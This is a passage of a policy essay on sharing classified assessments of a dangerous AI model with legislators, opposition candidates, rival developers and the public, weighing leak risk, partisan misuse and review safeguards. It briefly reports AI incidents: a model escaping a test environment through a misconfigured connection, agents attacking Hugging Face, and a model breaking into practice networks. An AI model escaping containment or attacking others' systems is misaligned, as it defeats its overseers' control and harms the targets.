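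The harm from a leak depends on which layer of the assessment gets out. Suppose each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking what they see, and a leak of the intelligence on adversaries would do 100 times as much damage as a leak of the headline finding. Showing the intelligence to eight people would then cause about four times as much expected damage as showing the headline to all 535 members. An agency can therefore reduce the expected damage more by separating the layers than by keeping the whole document from almost everyone.

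According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Senate rules already allow any senator to review the classified annex to the committee's intelligence bill. This suggests that access to a secret need not be limited to a handful of senators, though it doesn't prove that sharing it with all hundred is safe.

### Partisan use and silence

Opponents of briefing the other party worry that it will use secrets in its campaign. Kennedy's talk of a missile gap helped him in the 1960 election, although the intelligence behind it was wrong. An opposition candidate who learned that an AI model could break into well-defended networks might accuse the president of leaving the country defenceless, and the president could not correct her without revealing more classified information.

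Accusing the government of ignoring a danger is part of the opposition's job, and it is useful if the accusation is right. But voters can't check a claim based on a secret document. The government can exploit this too, as Trudeau did when he testified about Conservative names that Poilievre had not seen. Refusing to brief the opposition makes the problem worse, because then only the government has anything to quote from.

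The opposite worry is that a briefing will silence the person who receives it, as Poilievre feared. To reduce this risk, the government could confirm in writing that a briefing does not stop a politician from discussing anything already public, or anything she can show she learned elsewhere. Before the briefing, she could also give a parliamentary official a dated note of what she already knew. Neither measure would help her reveal information she learned only from the assessment. If she thought the public had to know it, she would still have to persuade the government to release it, use whatever protection her legislature gives to speeches, or risk prosecution.

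### Warning competitors

Telling competitors about a dangerous capability may speed up the race to build stronger models by showing them that it is achievable. It may also keep them from accidentally releasing a model with the same capability. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what officials tell them.

A report on an accident is usually safer to share than a report on a capability. If a model escaped from a test environment because of a badly configured network connection, competitors who learned this could fix their own connections, but the information would not help them build a better model. The House members' letter in September mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ExecutiveGov describes those at Anthropic and Meta as similar to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody has shown that an early warning from one company would have protected the others,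 but similar failures at three competitors make sharing such warnings worth trying.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to spread such warnings, because it does not require the Under Secretary to tell other developers about an incident. A competitor might first read about the faulty connection in the yearly summary, long after making the same mistake.

Capability findings are harder to share. A short warning gives a competitor less to copy than a full report, and if all developers receive it on the same day, none of them gets a head start. A company well behind the leaders would still learn something useful. Officials would have to weigh this against the chance that the company was about to release a similar model without checking it.

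### Three ways to share the Model X assessment

Many of these disputes are about particular layers of the assessment. The table shows who could receive each layer (the headline, the test method, the intelligence on adversaries and the company's secrets) under three possible American arrangements. An "outline" of the method gives the number of tests and the conditions but leaves out the tasks.

| Audience | Narrow | Middle | Open |
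|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | Headline and intelligence | Headline, full method and intelligence | All four layers |
| Other members of the intelligence committees | Nothing | Headline, full method and intelligence | All four layers |
| Committees that write AI laws | Nothing | Headline and full method | Headline, full method and intelligence |
| Other members of Congress | Nothing | The public summary | Headline and full method |
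| Opposition's presidential nominee | Nothing | Headline, and a tearline of the intelligence | Headline, full method and intelligence |
| Developer of Model X | Headline | Headline and outline of the method | Headline and full method |
| Competing developers | Nothing | A short warning at once, then the public summary | Headline, outline of the method and a tearline of the intelligence |
| Public | Nothing | A summary on a fixed date, with the headline and outline of the method | Headline and outline of the method at once |

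In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee could fill the role of the intelligence committees, and the leader of the opposition could fill that of the nominee.

The narrow arrangement protects the sources best and needs no new institutions. But it gives eight busy politicians a conclusion without the method they would need to question it, and the committees that write AI laws learn nothing.

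The open arrangement would let many more people find mistakes, but it has serious drawbacks. If every member of Congress could read the test tasks, the tasks would probably leak before long, and the NSA would have to replace them. Developers might also stop volunteering their models if more than 40 legislators could read their training notes.

Under the middle arrangement, the executive shares the developer's secrets with no one. Legislators rarely need those secrets to judge a test, and the developer could show them to a committee itself. The hardest choice is about the public summary, which could hurt the developer's sales and help criminals work out which model to look for. Officials could delay publishing it to give the developer time to fix its safeguards, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in someone's software. But if the developer had already released the model,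 its customers would be at risk during the delay.

### Safeguards

Any of these arrangements would work better if the government briefed both parties on the same day, from the same document and with the same officials present. An administration could not then give its allies extra time to prepare their story, and the parties could not later claim to have heard different things. The rule should also cover presidential nominees, who are currently briefed only as a courtesy from the sitting president. It also needs a deadline, because an administration could otherwise comply by briefing nobody.

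Legislators need cleared technical staff who can read the full method. Letting each of the Gang of Eight bring one expert would double the number of readers to 16. If each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, that would raise the chance of a leak from about 4 to 8 per cent. Four experts shared between the parties would raise it only to about 6 per cent, but both parties would have to trust them, and a ranking member might prefer to choose her own adviser. Congress could arrange clearances under either plan by changing its own rules, without the president's consent, but the agency would still decide whether an expert had a need to know.

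An agency should record serious disagreements among its testers, including which offices disagree and why. The Energy Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes is a good example. The Senate's intelligence bill would put into law the existing standards for intelligence analysis, under which analysts are already expected to explain their uncertainty. But those standards apply to intelligence reports and might not cover a test report from CAISI. Officials might soften a written dissent if they expected the opposition to quote it, so the version for legislators should include the testers' own words.

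The government could also commit to publishing a summary by a fixed date, for instance 60 days after the tests ended. For Model X, it might read: "On 2 March officials finished testing a commercial AI model without its safeguards. It broke into 31 of 40 practice networks. One of the three testing teams thought that real networks would be harder to enter." This leaves out the copied government systems, the intercepted messages and the developer's secrets, but outsiders could still ask sensible questions about it. A fixed date would make it harder for a government to hold a bad result until after an election, as Boris Johnson did with the Russia report. If officials had to withhold the whole finding, they could still say that they had tested a model, and when.

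Finally, someone outside the agency should review what it withholds. The FRONTIER Act has a weak form of this. A developer could redact parts of an independent audit before publishing it, and the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to decide whether the developer had redacted too much. Congress could not request such a review, and the Under Secretary works for the administration that the result might embarrass.

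A retired judge with a clearance and her own technical adviser would be more independent. She could read the whole assessment, compare it with the public summary, and say publicly whether the summary was fair without revealing what it left out. Marie-Josée Hogue did something close to this in Canada, though she was a serving judge leading a full inquiry. An American president would probably object to letting an outsider order the release of classified material, arguing that the Constitution gives him control of it. He would more easily accept a reviewer who could only give an opinion, but he could also ignore her.
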